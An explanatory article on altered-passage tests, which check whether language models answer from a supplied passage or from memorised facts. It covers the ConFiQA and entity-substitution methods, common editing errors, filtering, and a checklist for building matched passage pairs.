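# Altered Passages as a Test of Whether Language Models Reason or Repeat

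## What the test is and what it is meant to show

An altered-passage test is meant to show whether a language model's answer came from the passage it was given or from something it had memorised. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies to users. An evaluator takes a short passage, changes a well-known fact in it, and asks a question whose answer depends on the change. The model presumably used the passage if its reply fits the changed version, and presumably repeated something it had memorised if the reply is true in the real world instead.

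Ordinary reading questions cannot show whether a model reasoned from the passage or repeated something it learned in training. Suppose a passage mentions that Kyiv is in Europe, and someone asks a model which continent Kyiv is in. The model could correctly answer "Europe" without the passage, because the fact appears in many places in its training text.

This matters in practice because many systems fetch documents and give them to a model along with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Fetching them is pointless if the model answers from memory anyway. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that does this cannot keep up with facts that change after its training.

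Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, addressed the same ambiguity by removing information. They asked 39 models each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a passage that lacked the key information. A model that relies on the passage should answer the first time and decline the second. Most of the models tended to answer even without the key information, and some of those answers were correct, which suggests that they came from memory. Zhang and colleagues also explain why the question should stay the same while the passage changes. If a model does well on one set of questions with accurate passages and badly on a different set with altered ones, the second set may have been harder.

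Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. The article calls the science "far from settled", while noting that an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. So the dispute is more about how models reach difficult answers than whether they can. Altered passages help show whether a particular answer rests on the text supplied or on a stored fact, which is one part of that dispute.

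### The parts of a test

Researchers usually write the fact they mean to alter as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model learned in training and can state without being given a text. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The original passage contains the real-world fact, and the altered passage is the same text with the object of one or more triples replaced. Researchers often call the altered passage a counterfactual context.

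In this test, a conflict is one altered triple that contradicts what the model has in memory. The wider literature uses "knowledge conflict" more loosely. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds that this test doesn't cover: documents in the same prompt that contradict each other, and a model that gives different answers when the wording of a question changes.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA, a collection of 18,000 questions, from triples in the public database Wikidata. In one example, they changed the triple (Kyiv, continent, Europe) to (Kyiv, continent, South America). The passages below are shortened.

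| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Original passage | Kyiv, Ukraine's capital, lies in the northwest of Europe. More than 3 million people live there, and its history goes back to the 5th century. |
| Altered passage | Kyiv, Ukraine's capital, lies in the northwest of South America. More than 3 million people live there, and its history goes back to the 5th century. |
| Question | What continent is Kyiv located in? |
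| Passage answer | South America |
| Memory answer | Europe |
| Other answer | Asia, for instance, or a refusal to answer |

The passage answer is the one that follows from the altered passage. The memory answer is the one that is true in the real world and that the model has presumably memorised. Any response that matches neither is an "other" answer. Reading and remembering both lead to "Europe" with the original passage, but they lead to different continents with the altered one, so the reply can indicate which the model relied on.

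A model can be quite blunt when it answers from memory. Bi and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a passage that named Hikaru Nakamura as the author of *The Silmarillion*. Asked who wrote the book, the model named J.R.R. Tolkien and added "not Hikaru Nakamura", so it had evidently read the altered name and rejected it.

Researchers summarise many such replies with the memorisation ratio, which is the number of memory answers divided by the total number of memory and passage answers. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, Bi and colleagues found that the older Llama-2-7B gave the passage answer 61.5% of the time and the memory answer 25.6% of the time, so its ratio is 25.6 / (25.6 + 61.5), or 29.4%. The ratio excludes the remaining 12.9% of replies.

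The Kyiv question takes one hop, meaning one step in a chain of triples. A multi-hop question takes two or more. Another ConFiQA question is about the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship, so a model has to find the country first and then its head of state. In the real world, the chain runs through the United Kingdom to Charles III. In the altered passage, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. This makes two conflicts, and the passage answer is "Željko Komšić". A model might also take Moore's citizenship from the passage and the American president from memory. It would then answer "Joe Biden" (the president when Bi and colleagues wrote), which counts as an "other" answer even though it isn't random.

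Some evaluators use fictitious passages, in which invented names, numbers and dates replace all the familiar ones, so little in the passage contradicts what the model remembers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia excerpts this way and found that models did worse on the rewritten versions, even though they rarely gave the real-world answer.

### From a passage answer to reasoning

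If a model reads an altered passage and gives the answer that the passage supports, an evaluator may conclude that the model reasoned from the passage. That conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The two passages differ only in the altered fact. If they also differ in length, style or some helpful detail, that other difference may explain why the model's answers differ. The altered passage should also contain no leftover trace of the original fact.

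2. The model knew the original fact. A model that never learned where Kyiv is has no memory answer to give, so "South America" shows only that it can read. The test puts memory and passage in competition, and it takes two to compete.

3. The evaluator sorted the answers correctly. Each response has to go into one of three classes, and responses arrive as free text, with nicknames, hedges and sometimes both candidate answers in one sentence. An error at this stage changes the score without any change in the model.

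4. The model understood that it should answer from the passage. A person who reads that Kyiv is in South America might reasonably reply that the page is wrong. A memory answer is a failure only if the task made clear that the passage was to settle the matter.

5. The passage answer cannot be reached by copying. A model that finds the words after "continent of" and writes them out has used the passage, but it has not linked any steps together. For the word "reasoned" to apply, the answer must require more than locating a phrase.

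The first four premises (a clean pair, a known fact, correct sorting and a clear task) allow the evaluator to conclude that the model used the passage. To conclude that it reasoned, the evaluator also needs the fifth premise, that the model could not have answered by copying. Many careless claims about these tests come from confusing these two conclusions.

### Where minimally edited pairs came from

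The method is older than the worry about memorised facts. It began with a complaint that test sets often contain accidental patterns that let a program score well without the ability being tested. In one large collection of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appeared where the first sentence implied the second. A program could learn to treat "cat" as a sign that the implication failed, and this would raise its score because the test set had the same pattern.

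For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive as negative, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on the original reviews correctly labelled 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, where guessing would have given about 50%. It had apparently been using signals such as a film's genre, which the rewriting left unchanged. Training on both kinds of review raised its accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. The accuracy of BERT, a stronger language model of the time, fell much less on the rewritten reviews.

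*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general testing method. A contrast set is a group of examples that closely resemble one test example but typically have a different right answer. One set starts from a true caption about two similar-looking chow dogs in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the caption false. A model gets credit for consistency only if it labels every example in the set correctly. The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests.

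They distinguished their sets from adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes the input so that the model's answer changes although the right answer does not. In a contrast set the right answer does change, and the model errs by failing to give the new one. They also warned that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model has missed a distinction, but a run of right answers cannot confirm that it has grasped one, since nobody can write out every nearby variant. Altered passages have the same limit, which is one reason why inferring that "the model reasoned" from its answer about a passage requires so many premises.

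Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, brought edited pairs to multi-hop reading. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one paragraph. For one question a model had to work out whether two films were both documentaries, and it correctly answered yes. Ye and colleagues then changed "documentary" to "romance" for the first film, for the second, and for both. The model went on answering yes each time, so the original correct answer probably owed nothing to a comparison of the two films. They wrote 50 groups of four versions, 200 in all, and in roughly half of the groups the model never changed its answer. (Their main interest was in methods that explain a model's decisions by highlighting words. Two such methods had highlighted "documentary" as important.)

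Ye and colleagues also used distractors, which are added text that looks relevant but leads to a wrong answer. One question was about the government position a particular woman had held, and the model correctly answered that she had been a United States ambassador. After they inserted a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to secretary of state. It had been matching the phrase "government position" regardless of which woman the question was about. Researchers still edit HotpotQA in similar ways. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes 683 pairs in which a false answer replaces the true one throughout the relevant paragraphs.

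The early pairs could reveal shortcuts but were of little use for testing memory, because film reviews contain no public facts for a model to have memorised. Entity substitution in question answering made memory easier to test. Longpre and colleagues wrote software that replaces a named answer, such as Germany, with another, such as Taiwan, throughout a passage.

### Suppositions and edited weights

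An altered passage states a false fact plainly among true ones, with no "if" to mark it. This separates it from a "what if" question, although the two are easy to confuse. *IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 3,800 "what if" questions, including one about the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris if Los Angeles were on the east coast. The "if" in such a question signals that the real fact should be set aside.

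The sentence that introduces a counterfactual can itself contain a cue to the right answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) tested how models complete sentences about what families would feed their cats if cats had liked vegetables. GPT-3 preferred the counterfactual ending, such as "carrots" over "fish", in 71.3% of a large set of such items. The test then kept the same opening but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct. GPT-3's preference for the counterfactual ending dropped to 28.0%, but GPT-2's barely changed, from 53.7% to 51.9%. Most of the models tested seem to have relied on cue words such as "vegetables" rather than on the supposition.

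Suppositions also require a model to use its memory differently. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the example of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to drop one stored fact (Paris is in France) and keep another (the tower is in Paris). When the researchers gave models a premise that contradicted stored knowledge and asked a yes-or-no question about its consequences, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the rate for guessing. In a well-made altered-passage test, the passage contains every fact the question needs, so a model could pass while ignoring its memory entirely. A model that did the same with the Eiffel Tower question would fail, because it has to remember that the tower is in Paris.

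Some suppositions, such as that smartphones never became widespread, have no single right answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) include this one in *The Illusion of What If* and grade the chain of causes in a model's explanation instead of its conclusion. An altered-passage test cannot be graded this way, because it must distinguish an answer based on the passage from a different answer based on memory.

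Altering a passage leaves the model's weights (another word for its parameters) unchanged. Editing the weights aims to change the model's memory, so that it gives the new fact without being shown a passage. If the edit succeeds, memory and passage no longer conflict, and the test can't show which one the model used. Yamin and colleagues also found that further training on counterfactual examples, which changes the weights, often degraded other stored knowledge.

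The term "in-context editing" is unhelpful here, because the method changes no weights. The user puts the new fact in the prompt as an instruction. In one example from Bi and colleagues, the new fact is that Jared Kushner is a Canadian citizen, and the model has to name the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The expected answer is Ottawa. This is close to an altered passage, except that the new fact is a bare statement with no surrounding text.

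*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a method closer to weight editing, in which an edited passage is converted into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and the model answers the question with that adapter attached. As in other altered-passage tests, replies that match the edited value are counted separately from those that match the original. But the altered fact is now stored in weights, as the memorised one is, so a reply with the edited value shows that the adapter worked but is not evidence that the model consulted a text when it answered.

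## Building two passages that differ in one fact

The first premise is that the two passages differ only in the altered fact. To meet it, an evaluator picks a fact and a replacement for its object, finds or writes a text that states the fact, edits the text to make the replacement, and discards any faulty pairs. Each step can go wrong in its own way.

### Picking a replacement

Many later studies adapt the name-replacing software of Longpre and colleagues. The software starts from an existing reading test and keeps only the items whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.

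Longpre and colleagues wrote four rules for choosing the new name, which they call substitution policies. They illustrate the rules with a question about whom you meet at the gates of heaven and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates. They also asked people to judge, for 80 to 100 passages of each kind, whether the new name fitted the sentence grammatically, and to mark the words that answered the question.

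| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | Saint Peter becomes | Rated fluent | Raters marked the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus substitution | Answers of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity substitution | Wikidata entries of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
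| Type swap | Answers of a different type in the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |
| Alias substitution | Wikidata's other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

The raters marked the intended answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of those with corpus substitution. These percentages are rough because there were so few passages per policy, but they suggest a ceiling on model scores. A model that read exactly as well as the raters would score nine percentage points lower on the altered passages, for reasons unrelated to memory.

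Corpus and popularity substitution both replace one person with another, and both create the conflict that the test needs. Popularity substitution also lets the evaluator control how famous the new name is. Longpre and colleagues found that T5, a language model from Google, gave the new name more often when it was well known, at least on questions close to the ones it was trained on. An obscure replacement can therefore make an item harder for reasons unrelated to the altered fact. Choosing a new name about as famous as the original removes that difference.

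Alias substitution creates no conflict, because Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person, so it is useful as a control. A model that answered correctly from the original passage should do so again when only the name changes, but T5 gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Strict scoring explains part of this, since 40% of a small sample of those answers were variants of the original name. In most of the rest, T5 picked an unrelated phrase from the passage or made up an answer. Evidently, changing a name can cause errors even when the facts stay the same. Evaluators can add an alias version of each passage to estimate how many errors come from the edit itself.

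Longpre and colleagues used type swaps, which deliberately make a passage nonsensical, to test how models handle obviously wrong text. When a word replaced a date or number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. This result is weak evidence of how strongly a model relies on its memory in general, because the replacement was so odd that it made the edit obvious.

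Odd replacements also occur by accident, because "person" and "organisation" are broad categories. One altered passage from the same experiments has the New York Yankees baseball team playing someone called Hodgson, and another gives "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". It helps to draw the new object only from other triples with the same relation, as Cohen, Biran and colleagues do in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The capital of France can then become London, which is the wrong answer but is still a capital city.

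A shared relation isn't always enough, because the replacement also has to suit the subject. In one passage from Bi and colleagues, the Indian action film *Pulimurugan* becomes a "high-octane country music film", presumably because "genre" in Wikidata covers songs as well as films. In another, Paul Allen co-founds "United Nations Corporation", described as one of the world's largest technology companies. Microsoft and the United Nations both employ people, but only Microsoft fits the rest of the sentence.

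### Picking the facts

Longpre and colleagues used the facts that the questions in an existing dataset were about. For ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues chose the facts first and then had text written about them, which let them build chains of facts.

Bi and colleagues began with the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each month from 2016 to 2023. They kept the most popular subjects, judged by signs such as the number of links, because models are likely to know about them. They then chose 41 relations by hand, such as capital, spouse and head coach, and kept one object for each subject and relation, which left 5,042 entities and 30,295 triples. They linked these triples into chains of two, three or four hops, with no entity or relation repeated inside a chain.

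ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions, which differ in how much of a chain is false:

- The question-answering set (QA) has one triple per question, and that triple is altered.
- The multi-hop reasoning set (MR) has chains in which one randomly chosen triple is altered. From the new object onwards, the chain continues along true facts.
- The multi-conflicts set (MC) has chains in which every triple is altered.

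The Bobby Moore question comes from the MC set, so only the third row of the table is a real ConFiQA item. The first two rows illustrate the other two sets by applying their rules to the same facts.

| Set | Altered | Left true | Question | Passage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | Moore's citizenship: United Kingdom → United States | – | Which country is Bobby Moore a citizen of? | United States |
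| MR | Moore's citizenship: United Kingdom → United States | The US head of state is Joe Biden | Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship? | Joe Biden |
| MC | Moore's citizenship: United Kingdom → United States; US head of state: Joe Biden → Željko Komšić | – | Same as for MR | Željko Komšić |

One MR item concerns *Gully Boy*, an Indian film from 2019. Bi and colleagues changed its country of origin to the United States and asked for the currency of the film's country of origin. The answer based on the passage is the US dollar, which follows from the false claim that the film is American and the true fact that the United States uses the dollar.

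The question has to work for both passages in a pair. "Who is the head of state of the United Kingdom?" would be useless once the altered passage makes Moore American. Bi and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4 write questions that name the first subject in the chain and the relations that follow, but not the entities in between.

Some relations are unsuitable because they allow several true objects at once. ConFiQA's 41 relations include "position held", "award received" and "notable work". A passage that credits someone with a second award does not contradict the first, even if the dataset lists only one. A model can accept both, so the test has no conflict to measure. Relations with a single object at a time, such as a city's continent or a book's author, are safer.

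### Facts that would also have to change

Facts depend on each other, so changing one can make others false. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Their RippleEdits test evaluates methods that edit a model's weights by checking whether a model that has learned the first fact also gives the second. Editing a passage also causes ripple effects.

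The ripple effect of an edit is the set of triples that someone would have to add, change or delete to make everything consistent again. The size of that set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts.

By this measure, many ConFiQA edits are severe. In the altered Kyiv passage, the city is in South America but is still the capital of Ukraine. If a model answers "Europe", we can't tell from the answer alone whether it repeated what it memorised about Kyiv or combined the passage's mention of Ukraine with its knowledge of where Ukraine is. The second is a reasonable way to read a passage that contradicts common knowledge.

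This makes the first premise harder to satisfy together with the second, that the model had learned the original fact. Models have learned most about popular subjects, which also have the most facts attached to them. In RippleEdits, subjects chosen for their popularity appear in an average of 115 Wikidata triples, compared with 13 for subjects chosen at random. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect edits to popular subjects to be more severe. An evaluator can make both premises easier to satisfy by choosing a minor fact about a famous subject, such as who composed a film's music, rather than one that many other facts depend on.

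The next step is to check the passage for other facts that depend on the altered one. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. A change of mother, for instance, can affect siblings, aunts and uncles. An evaluator can use such a list to find sentences that contradict the altered fact. Editing those sentences makes the passage consistent, but the two passages then differ in several facts. Deleting the sentences from both passages is usually better, because it removes the contradiction and the passages still differ in only one fact. If a sentence has to stay, the evaluator should at least record that the passage contains more than one conflict.

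### Writing the text and editing it

Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write a true description of about 100 words for each subject, then replaced the object. If they had asked directly for a description of Kyiv in South America, the model might have left out the location or corrected it. Writing the true text first also lets both passages share their wording, as the Kyiv passages do.

The Bobby Moore passages are a much worse match. The original describes Moore as a central defender who captained England to victory in the 1966 World Cup. The altered passage calls him a "footballer and manager" who helped the American team to win it, and adds his birth in 1941, his time at Fulham and his death in 1993. The altered description looks as if it was written separately rather than edited from the original. The second halves of the passages also differ, because one describes the United Kingdom and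 the other the United States.

The second half differs because an edit that redirects a chain makes the rest of the chain depend on a description of a different country. One remedy is to describe both countries in both passages, so that only Moore's citizenship and any other altered facts differ. Each version then has a distractor, the country that the question doesn't need.

The memorisation ratio uses only the replies to altered passages, so a poorly matched original has little effect on it. The mismatch matters more in a comparison of a model's accuracy on the two versions. If accuracy falls by ten points, some of the fall may come from the extra details about Fulham.

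Text from a language model can also contain unplanned mistakes. Bi and colleagues changed the religion of Lal Bahadur Shastri, India's second prime minister, but their passage also gives his year of death as 1968 instead of 1966. The date is presumably ChatGPT-4's error. It adds a second conflict to a passage that should have only one, so someone should check the original passage for accuracy before altering it.

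#### Leftover mentions and pronouns

The most damaging editing mistake is to leave the original object somewhere in the altered passage. Bi and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing aliases and different grammatical forms of each name, but some mentions remained. Their altered passage about *Raiders of the Lost Ark* credits the film's music to Dan Romer but later praises "Williams' music". Llama-2-7B named John Williams as the composer, and Bi and colleagues present this as a case of a model answering from memory instead of from the passage. That may be right, but a reader who had never heard of the film could have found the name Williams in the passage.

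Another passage makes Angela Merkel a UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador but still describes her as leader of her party, the CDU. When asked what position she held in the CDU, the open model Mistral-7B answered that she was its leader. Bi and colleagues present this as a memory answer too, although it also follows from the passage. Leftover mentions like these inflate the count of memory answers, because a model can get the original fact from the passage itself.

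In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used simple rules to build 99,094 altered passages, mainly for training models to follow the text they are given. Their software finds the name that matches the answer and draws a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names. The replacement must be between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original. The software then swaps every occurrence. They acknowledge that it doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, so a woman who replaces a man may still be called "he", and a replaced organisation's initials may remain.

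The software then applies six checks to each pair:

- The replacement appears in the altered passage.
- The altered passage differs from the original.
- The altered passage has at least 50 characters.
- The replacement did not already appear in the original passage.
- The original name occurred no more than ten times.
- The replacement has at least two characters.

None of the six requires the original name to be gone. Ju and colleagues later checked for this in 200 passages, all of which passed, but they took all 200 from one of their two source datasets. In an example they print from the other dataset, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa. The new answer is Sri Lanka, yet the "modified" text still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This may be a mistake in the table. Running the same check on every passage would show whether any still contain the original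 name.

Searching for the whole original name isn't enough, as the Williams example shows. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* describes a stricter search that rejects a pair if the altered passage still contains the original answer or a listed alias. In many cases it also rejects a pair if the passage contains the last word of a two- or three-word name, which would have caught "Williams".

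#### Damaged grammar

Automatic replacement often breaks sentences. In the *Gully Boy* passage, "Set in the streets of Mumbai" became "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because the software treated the word "in" as India's country code, IN. In the Shastri passage, the politician is born into "a Candomblé's family", but Candomblé is an Afro-Brazilian religion.

A replacement can also change text that should have stayed the same. One question from Longpre and colleagues asks what is east of the Jordan River, and the original answer is the country of Jordan. In the altered passage, "His Airness", a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, replaces "Jordan" even in the river's name, which becomes the "His Airness River". No model could answer the question from this passage, because it no longer mentions the Jordan River.

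Broken grammar can lower a score by itself. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) reviews an earlier experiment in which models scored three to four points lower on passages with substituted names. The researchers who ran it noted that substitution can also damage a passage's grammar. A small drop like this therefore can't be attributed to memory alone. Human fluency ratings help identify bad items, and a version that replaces a name with an alias shows how models handle a similar edit that doesn't change the facts.

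Replacing a name can leave a passage grammatical but implausible. Ju and colleagues replaced Chicago with Amritsar, an Indian city, in a passage about the actor David Soul. In the altered passage, Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and there is a team called the "Amritsar White Sox". They list such results among the limitations of their dataset. The remedy is to replace "Chicago, Illinois" as a unit and to leave alone any team or company whose name contains the city's.

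### Rules or a language model

Most of these mistakes come from software that replaces strings of letters without regard to their meaning. A language model can do the editing instead. In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to make altered passages for training other models. The model first classified the original answer as a person, location, organisation, date or number, then proposed a different answer of the same type. Finally, it rewrote the passage to support the new answer, with instructions to adjust any words that depended grammatically on the old answer and leave everything else unchanged.

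This should handle "he" and "she", and a stray "in", far better than string replacement does. But the model might change more than it should, for example by tidying up an awkward sentence, dropping a detail that no longer fits or adding an explanation. Each of these would be another difference between the passages. Kehelella and Dutta also had the model describe its changes in a sentence or two. An evaluator shouldn't rely on that description, because an ordinary word-by-word comparison of the two texts will list every change.

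Rules, by contrast, change only the strings they match, so the rest of the passage stays identical, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result. They also need little computing power. Ju and colleagues processed 174,640 items in about five and a half hours on one machine without specialised chips.

In a third method, Shaier and colleagues hid the answer wherever it appeared in a passage and used DistilBERT, a small language model, to fill only those gaps. They generated ten candidates for each hidden answer and removed any identical to the original. The new word usually fits its sentence because the model generated it for that gap. But the filter removes only exact matches, so a synonym could get through. If "Holland" replaced "the Netherlands", the altered passage would still state the original fact.

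The most practical approach is probably to have a language model propose the replacement and a rule insert it, as in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. This gives plausible replacements and keeps the edit small, but it doesn't fix pronouns. An evaluator could then have a language model repair the grammar, and reject any pair where comparing the passages shows changes unrelated to the altered fact.

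### Filters and what they remove

Even careful editing produces many bad pairs. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026) reports how many in unusual detail. It draws on the first 2,000 validation questions in HotpotQA and the first 2,000 in MuSiQue, another collection of multi-hop questions. The table shows how many items remained after each stage.

| Stage | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
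|---|---|---|
| Suitable multi-hop questions | 1,612 | 1,179 |
| The answer is short and appears in the supporting paragraphs but not in the distractors | 1,246 | 973 |
| The replacement is usable and a search finds no remaining mention of the original answer | 942 | 674 |
| A language model gives the intended answer to each version | 683 | 417 |
| The tested model's written reasoning reaches the right answer for each version | 382–642 | 281–364 |

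Only 42% of the HotpotQA candidates and 35% of the MuSiQue candidates became verified pairs. The last row gives a range because the researchers applied its filter separately to each model they tested. They needed this filter for their experiment, which gave a model one version of a passage with reasoning the model had written from the other version. An ordinary altered-passage test could skip this filter.

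The filter in the fourth row removed 259 HotpotQA pairs. A pair may have failed because the edited passage didn't clearly support the new answer, or because the checking model, Google's Gemma 3, answered from memory even though the passage was fine. In the second case, the filter removes exactly the facts that models are most likely to answer from memory despite the passage, so the surviving pairs understate the influence of memory. An evaluator can guard against this by having people review a sample of the rejected pairs.

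If an evaluator filters pairs with the same model that is being tested, that model will get perfect or nearly perfect marks on the pairs that remain. In the October 2026 study, the checking model had also proposed the replacements, and one of the tested models was a newer member of the same family. A checker from an unrelated family would be better, and human readers would be better still.

Kehelella and Dutta also test whether the altered passage makes the new answer more predictable. This catches items where the model could have given the new answer without the passage. Giving the new answer to such an item would not be evidence that the model had used the text.

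Some leftover clues get past every automatic filter. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* acknowledges that an altered passage might still imply the original answer through a translation, part of a name or an unchanged fact. On HotpotQA, models stuck to their earlier reasoning 4.5 to 25.7 percentage points more often when it contained the original fact than when it contained the invented one. Leftover clues could explain this gap, but so could memory, since models may already know the original fact. The study can't rule out either explanation, so it reports the two directions separately.

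Filtering also narrows the kinds of facts a test covers. Ju and colleagues kept 56.7% of their items, and in 64% of those they discarded, the software couldn't match the answer to a recognised name. This removes most answers that are descriptions, common nouns or a plain yes or no. The remaining items are about people, places, organisations, dates and numbers, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of facts.

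### Pairs that contradict each other

A pair of passages that works alone can fail when an evaluator combines it with others. In the usual test, a model receives one passage at a time, so contradictions between items don't matter. But some systems search a shared collection of documents or facts, which contains every item's alterations. An evaluator might change *Gully Boy*'s country of origin to the United States in one passage, while another question depends on the film being Indian. A system that searched the collection would find both countries, and neither answer would be clearly right.

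Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tested a system that answers questions by looking up triples in a database. They wanted to put the facts from 1,000 items in ConFiQA's MR set into one database, with only one value for each combination of entity and relation, such as *Gully Boy* and country of origin. They used an optimisation program to find the largest number of altered items that could coexist, which was 356. The other 644 items kept their original facts.

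Nearly two-thirds of the items in that combined test have no altered fact, so a model could answer them correctly from memory. An average over all 1,000 items would make a system that ignores its sources look better than it should. The evaluator should report results on the altered items separately.

The limit of 356 also covers only the triples that the question depends on. Noonan and colleagues tested a system that searched the full ConFiQA passages, which contain many other statements that nobody had checked against the rest of the collection, so some contradictions may remain. An evaluator who plans to pool items would do better to choose all the alterations together at the start, assigning one value to each pair of entity and relation and using it wherever the fact appears.

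### A checklist for verifying a pair

1. Check the original passage for factual errors before editing it.
2. Confirm that the relation allows only one object at a time, so that the new object really does contradict the old one.
3. Confirm that the replacement suits both the subject and the relation, is about as well known as the original, and doesn't already appear in the passage.
4. Compare the two passages word by word. Every difference should follow from the altered triple.
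5. Search the altered passage for the original object, including surnames, initials, adjectives, translations and other aliases.
6. Read the altered passage for wrong pronouns, broken grammar and names that the edit changed by mistake. Make sure that everything the question mentions is still there.
7. List the facts that depend on the altered one. Delete them from both passages where possible, and count any that remain as additional conflicts.
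8. Have people answer the question from each passage, relying only on the text. They should give the original answer to one and the passage answer to the other.
9. Ask the question without a passage. If models already tend to give the passage answer, choose another replacement.
10. Make an alias version of the passage to measure the effect of an edit that changes no facts.
11. If the items will share a database or document collection, check every altered fact against all the other items.
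12. Record how many pairs each filter removed, and don't use the model under test as a filter.

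## Checking that the model knew the original fact

If a model never learned the original fact, it has no memorised answer to set aside when it takes the new fact from an altered passage. Its reply still counts as a passage answer and lowers the memorisation ratio, so the model's ignorance of the original fact can be mistaken for attention to the text.

If a model gives the memory answer only for facts it knows, then:

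share of memory answers = share of facts known × share of known facts on which the model keeps to its memory

Two models might each give the original answer, despite the altered passage, for half of the facts they know. If one knows 40% of the facts tested and the other knows 80%, they will give the original answer 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. The second model then appears twice as likely to ignore passages, although the two differ only in how many of the facts they know.

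Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. On altered passages, its memorisation ratio was 29.5% for the training questions and 1.5% for new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. Both figures come from the same model, so the lower one probably means that it had little stored knowledge that conflicted with the passages.

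### Popularity as a stand-in

The easiest check is to choose famous subjects and assume that models know about them. Bi and colleagues did this for ConFiQA and do not describe testing whether any particular model knew the facts. But a model may know a famous subject without knowing the one fact that the test alters. For example, it may know the plot and stars of *Gully Boy* but not who edited it.

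*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see how popularity affects storage and recall. A model had stored a fact if it could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It knew the fact only if it could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, rather than where Oasis played its first gig). For the strongest models, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. Popularity is therefore a fair guide to whether a strong model can produce a fact on request, but a poor guide to whether it has stored the fact.

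### The answer key and facts that go stale

Evaluators usually take the memory answer from the benchmark's answer key, which assumes that the model would give the same answer without a passage. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia without a passage, and an altered passage moves the capital from Canberra to Melbourne. If the model still answers "Sydney" after being given the passage, it has answered from memory, but evaluators count the reply as an "other" answer because the key lists Canberra.

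Keys also go out of date. ConFiQA lists Joe Biden as the head of state of the United States, which was true when Bi and colleagues published it in December 2024. Donald Trump took office the next month. What this does to a score depends on how an item uses the fact:

- If Biden is the memory answer, a newer model that ignores the altered passage will say "Donald Trump". The scorer files this under "other", the memorisation ratio leaves it out, and the model looks more faithful to the text than it was.
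- If the passage was meant to leave the presidency true, as in the version where only Bobby Moore's citizenship changes, a newer model now faces two conflicts instead of one.
- If an evaluator in 2024 had replaced Biden with Trump, the altered passage would since have come true. Reading and remembering would lead to the same answer, and the item would test nothing.

The dataset is still in use. Zhang and colleagues drew on it, along with three others, for the benchmark they published in October 2026.

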